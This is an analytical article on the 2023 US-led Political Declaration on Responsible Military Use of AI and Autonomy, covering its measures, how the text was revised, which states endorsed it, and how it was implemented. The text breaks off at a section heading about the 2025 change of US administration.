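# The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military AI: endorsement, implementation and fate

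## What the Declaration says and where it came from

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (the Declaration) sets out how armed forces should develop, deploy and use AI. The United States wrote it, issued it on 16 February 2023, and issued a revised text with other governments in November 2023. As a political declaration, it is a public statement of intent that creates no legal obligation. States that have publicly joined it are therefore called endorsing states rather than "signatories" or "parties", which are treaty terms. The November text consists of a preamble, ten measures lettered A to J, six commitments and a paragraph of definitions.

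### One country's text at The Hague

The United States presented the February text at the close of the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea organized in The Hague. The summit also ended with a Call to Action, a general appeal for responsible use and further dialogue, which more than 50 states joined, including China and the United States. Russia was not invited to the summit because of its invasion of Ukraine, according to the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*. The Declaration was much more specific than the Call to Action. Bonnie Jenkins, the US under secretary of state for arms control, invited all states to join it, as Reuters' *US issues declaration on responsible use of AI in the military* (2023) reported. No other state did so publicly at the time.

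The American preference for "responsible use" grew out of a years-long dispute at the United Nations over a treaty on autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where decisions need consensus. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note in the *American Journal of International Law*, reports that a clear majority of states want a binding instrument and that the United States opposes one. The United States argues that international humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in armed conflict, already applies to these weapons, that it is more useful to spell out how, and that non-binding practices leave militaries room to adapt. US officials, whose approach Jenkins called "responsible speed," also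 expected real gains from military AI, such as a clearer picture of the battlefield and so fewer unintended attacks and civilian deaths.

Advocates of a ban saw the Declaration as a way to bypass them. Shannon Bugos, in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023), wrote that it was motivated by pressure for a binding ban in the UN talks. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots complained in *USA announces feeble Political Declaration* (2023) that the United States and five allies had already proposed at the UN that states prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, and that the Declaration did neither. The complaint is accurate about prohibitions, since neither version of the text bans any autonomous weapons.

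Charles Dunlap, a retired major general and former senior Air Force lawyer, made the opposite objection, that limits beyond what the law requires could hamper commanders. In *Making Unilateral Norms for Military AI Multilateral*, Depp (2023) replied to the campaigners that shared norms do not rule out a later treaty, and to Dunlap that a weapon that behaves in unintended ways is of little use to a commander. Only the first argument depends on other states adopting the norms, and Depp himself warned that the Declaration could "die on the vine" without a serious American effort to recruit them.

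### Where the wording came from

Little in the February text was new. Sasha Baker, then the Pentagon's head of policy, said the Declaration built on the department's AI principles and its policy on autonomous weapons (Vergun, 2023, *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*).

The weapons policy is Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. The department reissued it three weeks before the Hague summit as the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its central rule is that the design of such weapons must leave room for the people who command and operate them to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when force is used. It also sets up a gate. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon system before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. Some systems skip the gate, including certain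 human-supervised defenses against incoming attacks. The directive forbids no particular weapon, as the Pentagon official Michael Horowitz told reporters, including Breaking Defense, at its release. (A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.)

The second source is a set of five ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in February 2020: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. An advisory body, the Defense Innovation Board, had spent 15 months on them, according to the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*. Much of the Declaration repeats them nearly word for word, so the United States was in effect asking other militaries to adopt its own rules. Under "equitable," the department commits to "deliberate steps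 to minimize unintended bias," a commitment repeated in the Declaration's February 2023 text. The language on well-defined uses and life-cycle testing comes from "reliable," and the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways comes from "governable."

### The ten measures

Measure A sets out the general duty that states should ensure their military organizations adopt and implement the principles. In *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a commentary for the Lieber Institute at West Point, Steene and Jenks (2023) stress that a government's political endorsement therefore creates work for its defense establishment. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons, helped develop the Declaration. The other nine measures fall into three groups, which the endorsing states later used for their working groups.

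**Oversight (B to D).** Under B, states take steps to ensure that their forces use AI lawfully. The text's example is legal reviews; Steene and Jenks add training and channels for reporting violations. States should also consider how AI could help them protect civilians. Under C, senior officials oversee the development and deployment of high-consequence applications, including weapons. This measure is modeled on the Pentagon's two-stage approval of autonomous weapons. Under D, states work to minimize unintended bias. The word "unintended" matters because some bias is deliberate. For example, a tool that screens officers for promotion might favor air defense specialists because the service wants more of them in senior posts.

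Measures E to G concern accountability. Measure E calls for appropriate care from the people who develop, deploy and use these systems. Under F, a state's own defense personnel must be able to see and audit the methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation behind a system. Measure G calls for training so that operators, and the commanders who approve a system's use, understand what it can and cannot do well enough to judge each situation and resist automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much.

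Measures H to J cover technical assurance. Under H, every system should have an explicit, well-defined use and be engineered for it. Measure I calls for rigorous testing of safety, security and effectiveness within that use, over the system's whole life. The order makes sense because testers cannot tell whether a system works unless they know what it is for. For systems that go on learning after deployment, states should also check that critical safety features have not degraded. Measure J covers safeguards against failure, such as being able to detect unintended consequences and switch off a system that causes them.

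### The six commitments

The measures are things states "should" do. The closing commitments are things endorsing states "will" do:

- implement the measures when they develop, deploy or use military AI;
- make their commitment public and release "appropriate information" on how they are implementing the measures;
- support other efforts to keep military AI responsible and lawful;
- continue discussions among themselves;
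- promote effective implementation, and refine the measures or add new ones;
- engage other states, including in other forums.

The firmer verb does not make the measures legally binding. Steene and Jenks write that the Declaration neither adds to nor alters a state's obligations under international law. A state that ignores measure I breaks a public promise, but no court or treaty body has a role. Using AI to attack civilians still violates the law of war, as it would without the Declaration. The text contains no deadline, inspection or penalty, and each government decides what information is "appropriate" to release. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association concluded in February 2023 that a state can endorse the principles, claim to follow them and "violate them with impunity."

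### From payroll to weapons

The Declaration applies to "military AI capabilities," a phrase that covers weapons but also finance, payroll and accounting software, tools for recruiting and promotion, systems that combine intelligence data, and decision aids for commanders. Steene and Jenks warn against reading it as a euphemism for weapons. The Declaration's scope is much wider than that of Directive 3000.09, which excludes unarmed platforms and cyber capabilities, and wider than that of the UN talks on autonomous weapons.

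Because the same measures have to suit both a payroll program and a missile, the drafters used flexible wording such as "appropriate" safeguards, "appropriate" care, and "appropriate and rigorous" testing. Steene and Jenks explain that rigor should rise with the consequences of failure. This is a sensible rule for engineers, but outsiders would struggle to use it to check whether a state has complied, because the state also judges how serious its own failures would be. The definitions are loose too. They describe AI as the ability of machines to perform tasks that would otherwise need human intelligence, and autonomy as a spectrum on which a system operates without further human intervention after activation. The endorsing states acknowledge in the same paragraph that others may understand the terms differently.

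### From twelve points to ten

The February text had twelve points, which Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* reprinted. Ten of them correspond one to one with the November measures. The drafters cut the point on nuclear weapons and moved the one on further discussions to the commitments. They also reworded the remaining points.

| Subject | February text | November text |
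|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Humans keep control of actions critical to decisions on use | No mention |
| Principles (A) | States adopt, publish and implement them | States ensure that their militaries adopt and implement them |
| Civilians (B) | No mention of using AI to protect them | States consider how AI could improve their protection |
| Care (E) | Includes "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Phrase gone |
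| Audit (F) | Methods and data are auditable | They are also transparent to defense personnel |
| Training (G) | Users understand the system's limits | Adds automation bias |
| Shutdown (J) | States design systems with the ability to disengage or deactivate | That ability is an example of a safeguard |
| Discussions | Twelfth point, with a sentence on exports | A commitment; exports gone |

Depp (2024), in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, reviewed the revision and judged every change except the nuclear one to be either an improvement or very minor. Two rows of the table are hard to reconcile with that view. In February the ability to shut a system down was a design requirement, but by November it was only an example of what a state might do. The revision also deleted the phrase about human judgment, which CNAS (2023), the Washington think tank where Depp worked, had called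 a centerpiece of the US position in the UN talks. The phrase is deliberately flexible, since the US mission to the UN explained in 2016 that the right level of judgment varies with the setting (Just Security, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, 2026). Still, without it, the closest thing to a rule about human control is measure G, on training people to make "context-informed judgments." Steene and Jenks comment on measure E without mentioning the deletion.

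Depp also wrote, mistakenly, that the November text "completely abandoned" the commitment to go on discussing implementation and to promote the practices to others. Both undertakings appear, as the fourth and sixth commitments, in the text that the Lieber Institute printed with Steene and Jenks's commentary. The November text did drop the sentence about exports, under which states would have discussed how to apply the practices when they sell military AI abroad.

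The largest loss was the nuclear clause, which had called on states to "maintain human control and involvement" in every action critical to informing and carrying out decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. In 2023 Depp had expected easy agreement on it, since no country had said that it wanted AI to control nuclear launches. A year later he said the clause had been dropped because many of the states that joined were reluctant to agree to rules for nuclear weapons, which they felt would legitimize the weapons.

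Depp names no state and cites no document for this, but the clause's later history is consistent with it. The clause reappeared almost word for word in September 2024, in the Blueprint for Action that REAIM (2024) produced at its second summit, in Seoul, with the qualification "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons." That qualification addresses exactly the objection Depp described. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping also affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but endorsing the Declaration does not commit a state to this.

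### The case for a confidence-building measure

*How the United States Can Set International Norms* (Kahn, 2024) offers the best-developed account of how the Declaration can be useful without binding anyone or banning anything. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University, classes the Declaration as a confidence-building measure, an arrangement for sharing information or showing restraint that lowers the risk of war by misunderstanding. One of her Cold War examples is the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for warships and aircraft operating close to one another. The rules were meant to make captains less likely to mistake a clumsy maneuver for an attack, and neither navy had to give up any ships.

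Kahn sees a similar danger in AI systems. They are often brittle, so one that performs perfectly in tests can fail in the field. A rival who sees a drone stray across a border cannot easily tell whether it malfunctioned or was sent, and may respond as if it was sent. The Declaration could help because states that test their systems and train their operators should have fewer such accidents, and explaining their practices to one another should make them slower to misread the accidents that still happen.

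The first of these benefits doesn't require trust between rivals, since a state that tests its own drones properly makes accidents rarer for everyone. The second is less certain. Measure F lets a state's own defense personnel examine a system's design, but Steene and Jenks say it gives outsiders no right to do so. Other governments have to rely on the commitments to release information and keep talking for reassurance. Kahn therefore called the Declaration a first step, and argued that the next task was to sustain progress on implementation and find a way to measure it.

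## Which states endorsed it, and what endorsement shows

The number of states endorsing the Declaration rose from one to 58 in about two years, with most of the growth in November 2023. This number is the easiest part of the Declaration's progress to measure, but it is harder to interpret because a government could join without changing how its armed forces work.

### From one state to 58

The United States was the declaration's only backer until 1 November 2023, when, according to Kahn, Vice President Kamala Harris announced at Britain's AI Safety Summit that 31 countries had endorsed it. Steene and Jenks give 32 for the same day; the extra state may be the United States. On 13 November the State Department listed 45 endorsing governments besides the United States in its announcement, *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*.

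Later totals come from several sources. Horowitz gave one at a think-tank event in January 2024, and DefenseScoop's *US eyes first multinational meeting to implement new ‘responsible AI’ declaration* covered the event. *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, gives the total for the first plenary in March 2024. Palayer and Bruun's *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives the total for the end of 2024. The United States gave the latest official figure in a submission to the UN.

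| Date | Endorsing states | Includes the US? |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | 1 | Yes (the US alone) |
| 1 November 2023 | 31 or 32 | Unclear |
| 13 November 2023 | 46 | Yes |
| 9 January 2024 | 51 | Yes |
| 19–20 March 2024 | 54 | Probably |
| End of December 2024 | 58 | Probably |
| March 2025 | 58 | Probably |

The "probably" is based on Breaking Defense's *40-plus countries convening next week to thrash out ‘responsible AI’* (2024), which was published a few days before the plenary. It compared a total of 53 endorsing states with an earlier total of 46 that included the United States.

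About 14 governments joined in the first two weeks of November 2023, and eight more had joined by the plenary. Only four more joined in the year after the plenary, all before the end of 2024. The slowdown therefore began under the Biden administration, which had championed the text. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) classes the initiative as "slow-expanding," which fits that year much better than the first months.

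### Who joined

Of the 46 endorsing states listed in November 2023, 29 belonged to NATO, which was every member at the time except Norway and Poland. Australia, Japan and South Korea are US allies under separate treaties. Nine more were European states outside NATO, such as Austria, Ireland and Georgia. The other five were Liberia, Libya, Malawi, Morocco and Singapore. This list only partly supports a senior State Department official's statement to Breaking Defense in March 2024 that the endorsing states were not "a US-NATO 'usual suspects' list."

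No Latin American state was on the November list. One had joined by January 2024, when Kahn noted that the endorsing states covered all five of the UN's regional groups. Depp later named the Dominican Republic among the endorsers. Breaking Defense also named Bahrain, New Zealand and Ukraine, none of which had been on that list.

Israel is the most significant late joiner. It had not endorsed the Declaration by March 2024, but in 2025 it told the UN that it had "recently endorsed" it and looked forward to joining future meetings. The total was 58 in both December 2024 and March 2025, so Israel either joined in 2024 or became the 59th state after March 2025.

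Only these five late joiners can be named with confidence. The official total of March 2025 came without a list, so the identity of the other seven or so is less certain. They cannot have much changed the group's makeup, which is mostly European. Depp wrote that more than half of the endorsing states were European, which understates the share. If Türkiye, Cyprus and the Caucasus are counted as European, so were 36 of the original 46 endorsers, and Ukraine brings the number to at least 37 of the 58.

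### Who stayed out

In March 2024, Fox News listed China, Russia, Saudi Arabia, Brazil, Israel and India as the notable absentees. Nothing suggests that any of them except Israel joined later. Few absent governments have explained why they did not endorse the declaration, so their reasons have to be inferred from what they did elsewhere.

China is the most instructive case because it had accepted a vaguer text, the Hague Call to Action, before staying out of the Declaration. Wang's *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join* reported analysts' view that Beijing was more interested in multilateral talks than in limiting its military options. China also declined the Seoul Blueprint in 2024. It objected mainly to the language on human involvement in nuclear decisions, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*.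 That objection cannot explain why it stayed out of the November 2023 Declaration, because the drafters had already cut the nuclear clause. The analysts' explanation therefore looks more likely, though China may also have disliked joining a US-written text.

Russia made a similar complaint in 2024, when it opposed a Dutch and South Korean resolution on military AI at the UN. Palayer and Bruun report that it objected, among other things, that the draft reflected the views of a non-inclusive group of states. That objection would apply more strongly to a text from Washington. There is less evidence of India's and Saudi Arabia's reasons, although India, like China, attended the Seoul summit and did not endorse its Blueprint.

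A preference for negotiated rules may help explain why Brazil did not endorse the Declaration, but other states that wanted further rules did endorse it. In September 2025 Brazil spoke at the UN talks for 42 states that were ready to negotiate a new instrument on autonomous weapons, without settling whether it should be binding. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a SIPRI chapter (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), lists the 42. At least 20 of them had endorsed the Declaration, including France, Germany and Austria, which is the main sponsor of the General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons. These 20 kept pressing for negotiations at the UN, which is evidence against the campaigners' fear that the Declaration would draw governments away from the talks there.

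#### Norway and the Philippines

Depp wrote in March 2024 that the Philippines and Norway, which had not endorsed the declaration, should be "the top priority" for American diplomacy. The Philippines mattered because the United States might base autonomous systems there, and Norway because it was a close NATO ally. He worried that a country that considers such weapons unsafe might refuse to let its forces operate alongside them.

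There is no sign that either joined. In 2023 the Philippines co-sponsored a draft treaty protocol on autonomous weapons. That year it also told a conference in Costa Rica that it was open to voluntary norms only so far as they "help bring us closer to legally binding frameworks," according to the Philippine Department of Foreign Affairs' *Regional conference on the social and humanitarian impact of autonomous weapons*. A US text does not easily meet that condition, since the United States opposes such a treaty, but the Philippines has not publicly cited this as a reason not to join.

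Norway seems to have adopted much of what the Declaration recommends without endorsing it, so a list of endorsing states is a poor guide to which militaries have such rules. Norway's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General pursuant to UNGA resolution 79/239* (2025) does not mention the Declaration, whereas Israel and Ukraine both cited their endorsement in theirs. The omission is weak evidence, but a government that had joined would have had good reason to mention it. Norway instead described the principles in its 2023 defense AI strategy, which include legal review of new weapons, training for operators, explicit and well-defined uses, testing over the whole life cycle, and the means to correct a system that behaves in unintended ways. These closely match the Declaration's measures B, G, H, I and J. The clearest difference is that Norway also insists on "meaningful human control,"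 a phrase that the United States dismissed in its own submission as a political slogan.

### Was uptake limited?

Palayer and Bruun write that the February text received "limited endorsement" from other states, but no other state endorsed it. Whether endorsement of the November text was also limited depends on the measure used.

The 58 endorsing states make up about 30% of the world's states, which is ordinary for a voluntary text on AI. In *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, Horowitz and Kahn report that about 60 states backed each of the first two REAIM documents, and Palayer and Bruun put the exact figure for the Seoul Blueprint at 63. Nearly as many states endorsed the Declaration, though it called for more than the Call to Action did. It also reached far more states than the AI Partnership for Defense, the Pentagon's earlier forum for sharing practices on military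 AI, which Kahn says had 16 participating countries.

The result is weaker when measured by the share of leading military AI powers that endorsed. There is no agreed ranking, but Horowitz and Kahn call the United States and China the global leaders in AI, and only the United States has endorsed. Three of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council have done so, as have four of the nine states with nuclear weapons, now that Israel has joined. The number of states behind a text is a poor guide to whether it includes the most important ones. The Bletchley Declaration, which came out of the November 2023 summit in Britain and does not cover military AI, had only 28 participants, but they included both China and India, according to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*.

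A third measure would be the number of states whose behavior the declaration changes. This is the measure that matters for safety, but nobody has a figure for it. The United States would not count, because it drew the text from policies it already followed. Close allies with similar rules would add little. The total would mainly include states that lacked such practices when they joined and have since adopted them, or will do so before they field AI systems.

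### From endorsement to a norm

Supporters of the Declaration expected the number of endorsing states to matter eventually even if early joiners changed little. Spelled out, their argument has four premises:

1. A government that endorses the measures in public gives its military a reason to adopt them and gives others a standard to hold it to.
2. When many different kinds of states do this, the measures start to look like what any responsible military does, and less like American policy.
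3. Undecided governments then find it more costly to ignore them.
4. Some of those governments change their practices as a result.

Kahn argued in January 2024 that broad participation was "crucial" because states other than the great powers will also use military AI. She cited a State Department official who wanted support from Asia and Latin America as well as NATO. She also argued that confidence-building measures work cumulatively. During the Cold War, the Washington–Moscow hotline, the rules for incidents at sea and the duty to give notice of large troop movements each addressed a narrow danger and reinforced the others. On this view, the Declaration doesn't need to have much effect by itself, provided that other arrangements follow.

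Depp objected two months later that talking only to states that already agree "is simply writing down an existing norm." He argued that a norm constrains governments when it reaches those that would not otherwise have followed it, and he looked for such governments in Latin America, Africa and Southeast Asia. Still, both he and Kahn regarded the number of endorsements as a success, though Depp added that there was "still a long way to go" and Kahn warned that the Declaration must not be the only step. They were writing in early 2024, when the total was still climbing. Only four more states joined after that, so the broadening Depp wanted mostly did not happen.

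Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, doubted that the membership could affect the most dangerous cases. He told Fox News in March 2024 that the meetings were commendable but brought together "a hodgepodge of nations" to share information, and that the countries with the most worrying military AI were missing. His objection is stronger against the hope that the Declaration will reassure rivals than against the hope that it will reduce accidents. China does not attend the meetings to hear how the United States tests its systems, but reducing accidents does not depend on rivals joining.

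Three endorsing states show where each argument holds.

Kahn cites Malawi as an example of a country that hopes AI will speed up its digitalization. Malawi is not an obvious endorser, and it is in one of the regions where Depp wanted more members. Its endorsement probably changed little at the time, because its forces presumably had few AI systems to which the measures could apply. Any benefit would come later. The State Department official told Breaking Defense that sharing policies would help less wealthy countries "get ahead of the issue" before they invest in military AI. That is a sensible aim, and cheaper than fixing bad procurement afterward, but no one can check whether it has worked in Malawi until the country buys military AI.

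Singapore is a better fit for Depp's objection. It is a leader in AI and not a treaty ally of the United States, so its endorsement makes the measures harder to dismiss as NATO policy. But Singapore already supported the general idea, and nothing suggests that the Declaration changed its views. It joined in the first wave and in 2024 co-hosted the Seoul summit on responsible military AI.

The hardest test is Israel, which uses AI in war, including a system called Gospel that helps designate targets for strikes. Montgomery's argument is weaker now that Israel has joined, because it has such capabilities and was on the list of notable absentees. But the four premises hold only if joining affects what Israel does, and its submission to the UN gives little sign of this. Israel listed legal reviews, senior oversight and appropriate care as practical measures that states should take, largely in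 the Declaration's own words. It left out the measures on bias, auditing, training, well-defined uses, testing and safeguards against failure. Israel offered its list as a selection, so the omissions do not amount to a rejection. But the missing measures would require the most specific engineering and record-keeping from a military that already uses these systems, and Israel reported no change to its own procedures.

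Even a much less demanding government could have joined easily. Palayer and Bruun note that in the UN talks, Türkiye treats an agreed definition of autonomous weapons as a precondition for discussing regulation. Yet it endorsed the Declaration, which leaves its key terms open to interpretation. These positions are compatible because the Declaration doesn't regulate anything. This made it easy to recruit states, but it also makes the first premise depend heavily on what governments did after they joined.

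In a February 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Horowitz and Kahn proposed that the REAIM summits take over some of the Declaration's "capacity-building work," the practical help that states gave one another in carrying out its measures.

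## What was done to carry it out

A government that endorsed the Declaration could follow up by meeting other endorsing states, by adopting or rewriting national policy, or by changing what its armed forces do. The public record contains one well-documented meeting and a few policies that the Declaration may have influenced. No change in practice is publicly known. An attendance list and an agenda are enough to show that a meeting took place. Crediting the Declaration with a policy requires a document newer than the endorsement and some sign that the endorsement influenced it. Changed practice is the hardest to establish because the evidence would be in test records, training schedules and decisions to delay or reject a system, and militaries keep nearly all of these private.

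### The plenary at College Park

The endorsing states held their first plenary on 19 and 20 March 2024 at the University of Maryland in College Park, near Washington. The university's *Global Leaders Convene at UMD to Advance Responsible AI* (2024) gives the attendance as 161 representatives of 60 countries, some of whom attended online. According to Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push*, 46 of those countries were endorsing states, including the United States, and 14 were observers. Eight of the 54 states that had endorsed by then were therefore absent.

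Admitting observers helped with recruitment. Peru attended as an observer and later endorsed the declaration, as it reported in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (2025), a collection of government views. Peru is the sixth late joiner that can be named. The European Union wrote in the same collection that all its members had joined, which implies that Poland had too.

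Much of the agenda came from the Pentagon. Matthew Kuan Johnson, the chief architect of its Responsible AI Toolkit, walked delegates through the toolkit. The department had released these online materials in November 2023 to help officials apply its AI principles. South Korea, Ukraine and the Netherlands described how they were developing policies to carry out the measures. Delegates repeatedly discussed unintended bias, which can lead a military system to mistake a noncombatant for a target.

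The preparations for the conference may have mattered as much as the speeches. A State Department official told Breaking Defense that the conference had forced governments to work out whom to send and which of their agencies should take part. That was a modest but useful result in any country where nobody had yet taken charge of policy on military AI. Madeline Mortelmans, then the acting assistant secretary of defense for strategy, set a higher standard when she said after the meeting that the Declaration was "not just a piece of paper" and concerned what states actually do. Two days of briefings could not meet that standard, and the delegates left the detailed work to three groups.

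### The working groups and the second plenary

| Group | Leads | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Austria, later with Germany | B to D: lawful use, senior oversight, unintended bias |
| Accountability | Canada and Portugal | E to G: care, auditability, training |
| Assurance | United States and Bahrain | H to J: defined uses, testing, safeguards |

The United States took the most technical group because, Mortelmans said, it had the most to offer there. The groups were to work for a year and present their findings at a second plenary in 2025, at a location not yet chosen. US officials wanted to repeat this cycle every year, with different endorsing states as hosts. Between plenaries, smaller groups of countries would run workshops and wargames and report to the plenary, which would record the lessons and set the next year's agenda. The plan depended heavily on the plenary because the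 groups had no other body to report to.

No record has surfaced of a second plenary, or of any guideline, report or list of practices from the three groups, though they may have circulated papers privately. The best public evidence of their work comes from the oversight group. Austria told the United Nations in April 2025 that it and Germany had been helping states share best practices and formulate policies. Neither country named a document, a meeting or a practice that another state had adopted. Germany still expected the process to continue, and wrote that it would keep working to implement the Declaration and broaden support for it.

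Supporters also presented the process at the UN, in a 72-minute side event called "Delivering Concrete Solutions" that UN Web TV recorded. The exact date is uncertain, but the announcement mentions ten measures, which places the event after November 2023, and describes endorsing states as already working together, which suggests that it followed the plenary. October 2024 is a plausible guess, because governments hold many side events during the annual session of the General Assembly's disarmament committee. South Korea held one on the REAIM summits on 7 October 2024, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Calendar of events for First Committee 2024* (2024). The event was due to cover expert exchanges, best practices and help for states with less experience, but the announcement named no finished product.

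### What a state would have to publish

Outsiders could still have learned a good deal if governments had reported individually. But the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* sets no deadline for publishing information on implementation and provides no template, reviewer or standard, so a government could satisfy this commitment with either a press release or a detailed audit.

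Measure I, on testing, shows how much this leaves open. Suppose an army fields software that picks out military vehicles in drone video, and the defense ministry announces that the software has passed rigorous tests. To judge that claim, an outsider would need to know:

- the defined use, including the types of vehicle, terrain, weather and camera;
- who ran the tests, and whether they used footage that the developers had not used for training;
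- the error rates, and the pass mark that the ministry had set beforehand;
- what the ministry did about any failures;
- when it tests the software again after an update;
- how many of the army's other AI systems go through the same process.

A single accuracy figure would not be enough. Suppose the software spots 95% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 1% of civilian ones. If 100 military and 10,000 civilian vehicles pass along a road, it will correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 100. The ministry could truthfully announce that the software had classified 99% of all vehicles correctly, even though more than half of its alerts were false. That might be acceptable for deciding where an analyst should look next, but disastrous for choosing what to shoot at.

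Governments have a good reason to withhold some of this, since an enemy could use error rates broken down by weather and terrain to work out when and where to hide. But a ministry could still give outsiders something to check by publishing its test procedure, how many systems it had tested and how many it had sent back for changes. It could also let an independent reviewer see the secret results and state publicly whether the ministry had followed the procedure.

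A few days after the plenary, Johnson said that militaries needed benchmarks, tests and metrics "so you can actually demonstrate how you are following the principles."

### What endorsing states reported in 2025

The UN collection gave governments an easy opportunity to describe what they had done. It contains submissions from 31 member states, not including the United States. Fourteen mention the Declaration, and all 14 had endorsed it: Austria, Germany, Greece, Israel, Italy, Japan, Lithuania, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Peru, Singapore, South Korea, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Most of them said little more than that they had endorsed or supported it. At least three other endorsing states, Finland, France and Spain, sent submissions that do not mention the Declaration. The UN had asked about military AI in general, so the omission does not show that these governments had neglected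 it.

Some of the policies these states described predate the Declaration, so they cannot have resulted from it. Singapore announced its principles for military AI in 2021, two years before it endorsed the Declaration. Those principles already called for well-defined uses, testing suited to the intended use and steps to minimize unintended bias. Germany and Lithuania pointed to the principles of responsible use that NATO adopted in 2021.

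The timing is stronger evidence of implementation in the United Kingdom's case. In November 2024, about a year after the country endorsed the Declaration, its Ministry of Defence published *Dependable artificial intelligence (AI) in defence*, which directs the ministry's teams on how to put ethical principles into practice. One would expect such a document from a state that took the Declaration's measures seriously, but the principles it applies are Britain's own. The British submission mentions the Declaration separately, as one of several initiatives that had improved understanding of the risks and opportunities.

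The guidance also left open whether British practice was good enough. In October 2026, *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) still urged the government to invest in safeguards such as mandatory testing and transparency about implementation. Britain plans to spend more than $6.6 billion on autonomous systems by 2030, so the quality of its practice will matter more as those systems arrive.

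Japan's policy also came after its endorsement. In July 2024 its defense ministry published a basic policy on AI that names seven areas of use, from detecting targets to office work, and treats human involvement as essential. Japan's submission repeats measure H, on well-defined uses, almost word for word. This is the closest thing in the collection to a link between the Declaration and a new national policy, but it is not conclusive, because the ministry cited Japanese guidelines for business and discussions abroad as its reference for reducing risks.

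In 2024, South Korea set up a Defence Data and AI Committee as its defense ministry's highest decision-making body on data and AI. The committee resembles the senior oversight in measure C, but South Korea did not attribute it to the Declaration. South Korea was also preparing to host the second REAIM summit that year, which would have been reason enough to create the committee.

Similar wording is weak evidence of influence, because many governments were drawing on the same ideas. Like the Declaration, Spain's 2023 defense strategy calls for auditable methods, well-defined uses and the ability to switch a system off, but Spain linked its strategy to NATO's. India, which has not endorsed the Declaration, is developing a way to evaluate military AI for reliability, safety, transparency, fairness and privacy. Norway had most of the same rules without joining. A policy that cited the Declaration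 as its reason would be much better evidence, but none of the 31 governments described one. None reported that its military had delayed, altered or rejected a system because of the Declaration.

### How another voluntary declaration was followed up

Political declarations can give outsiders more to work with than this one does. In November 2022, 83 states endorsed another non-binding declaration, on protecting civilians from explosive weapons in populated areas. The International Network on Explosive Weapons (INEW), a coalition of non-governmental organizations, had campaigned for it for more than a decade and took part in the consultations that produced it.

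The coalition then wrote a guide to carrying it out, INEW's *Political Declaration on the Use of Explosive Weapons in Populated Areas* (2024). The guide turns the commitments into questions that anyone can ask a government, such as whether it has shared the text with its armed forces and whether it has appointed someone to lead the work. INEW's research arm, the Explosive Weapons Monitor, committed to collecting good examples of national policy and practice and sharing them with other states.

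The military AI Declaration has no comparable checklist or monitor. The comparison is a little unfair because skipped software tests are harder for researchers to detect than bombing casualties. An implementation guide also does not show that any air force has changed how it chooses its weapons. Still, a similar monitoring group could ask every endorsing state whether it has a written testing policy and a named official responsible for it, since the answers would not reveal military secrets.

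### Closed talks and the charge of fragmentation

The endorsing states chose to meet without non-governmental groups. Mallory Stewart, then the assistant secretary of state responsible for arms control, defended that choice to Breaking Defense after the plenary. She argued that different forums suit different conversations. In her account, the UN brings together all countries on all issues, the REAIM summits include activists and other non-governmental groups, and the Declaration's meetings let governments discuss their difficulties in private. Her argument has some merit, because a defense official is unlikely to describe a failed test in front of rivals and campaigners.

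Other governments objected that there were already too many forums and some left out most of the world. In its submission to the United Nations, Egypt warned of "competing processes" and asked for a single track under the UN. Pakistan accepted that initiatives outside the UN could encourage dialogue, but said they lacked universal participation and would fragment the debate if states pursued them in isolation. Russia repeated its complaint about non-inclusive groups of states, this time calling the REAIM summits "divisive." The Secretary-General observed that states had mostly discussed military AI outside the UN, and recommended that they take steps toward a dedicated process there.

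The critics wanted different things, so moving the talks to the UN would not by itself have united them. Russia preferred the existing expert group on autonomous weapons, where it can block any decision. Egypt considered that group unsuitable because its membership is not universal and its mandate is too narrow. Pakistan wanted to divide the subject among several UN bodies. South Korea, which supports both the Declaration and the UN talks, saw the forums as complementary.

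The complaint about exclusion is harder to answer than the one about fragmentation. Countries outside the process have little reason to adopt practices they did not help shape and cannot read. Stewart's argument justifies keeping the discussions private, but not the results. A working group could have published the testing or training practices it recommended without revealing anything it heard in confidence.

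## What happened after the US administration changed in 2025

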